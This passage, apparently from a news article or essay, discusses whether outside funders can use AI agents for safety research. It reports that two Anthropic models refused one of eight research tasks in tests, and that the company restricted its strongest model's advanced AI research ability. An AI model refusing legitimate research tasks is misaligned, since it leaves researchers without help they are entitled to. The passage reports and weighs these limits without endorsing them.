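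But outside funders may not be able to buy the best agents. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, two Anthropic models refused one of the eight tasks. Such limits may slow people who would misuse the models, but they could also leave a wealthy donor with weaker automated researchers than the companies whose systems the donor wants to make safe.
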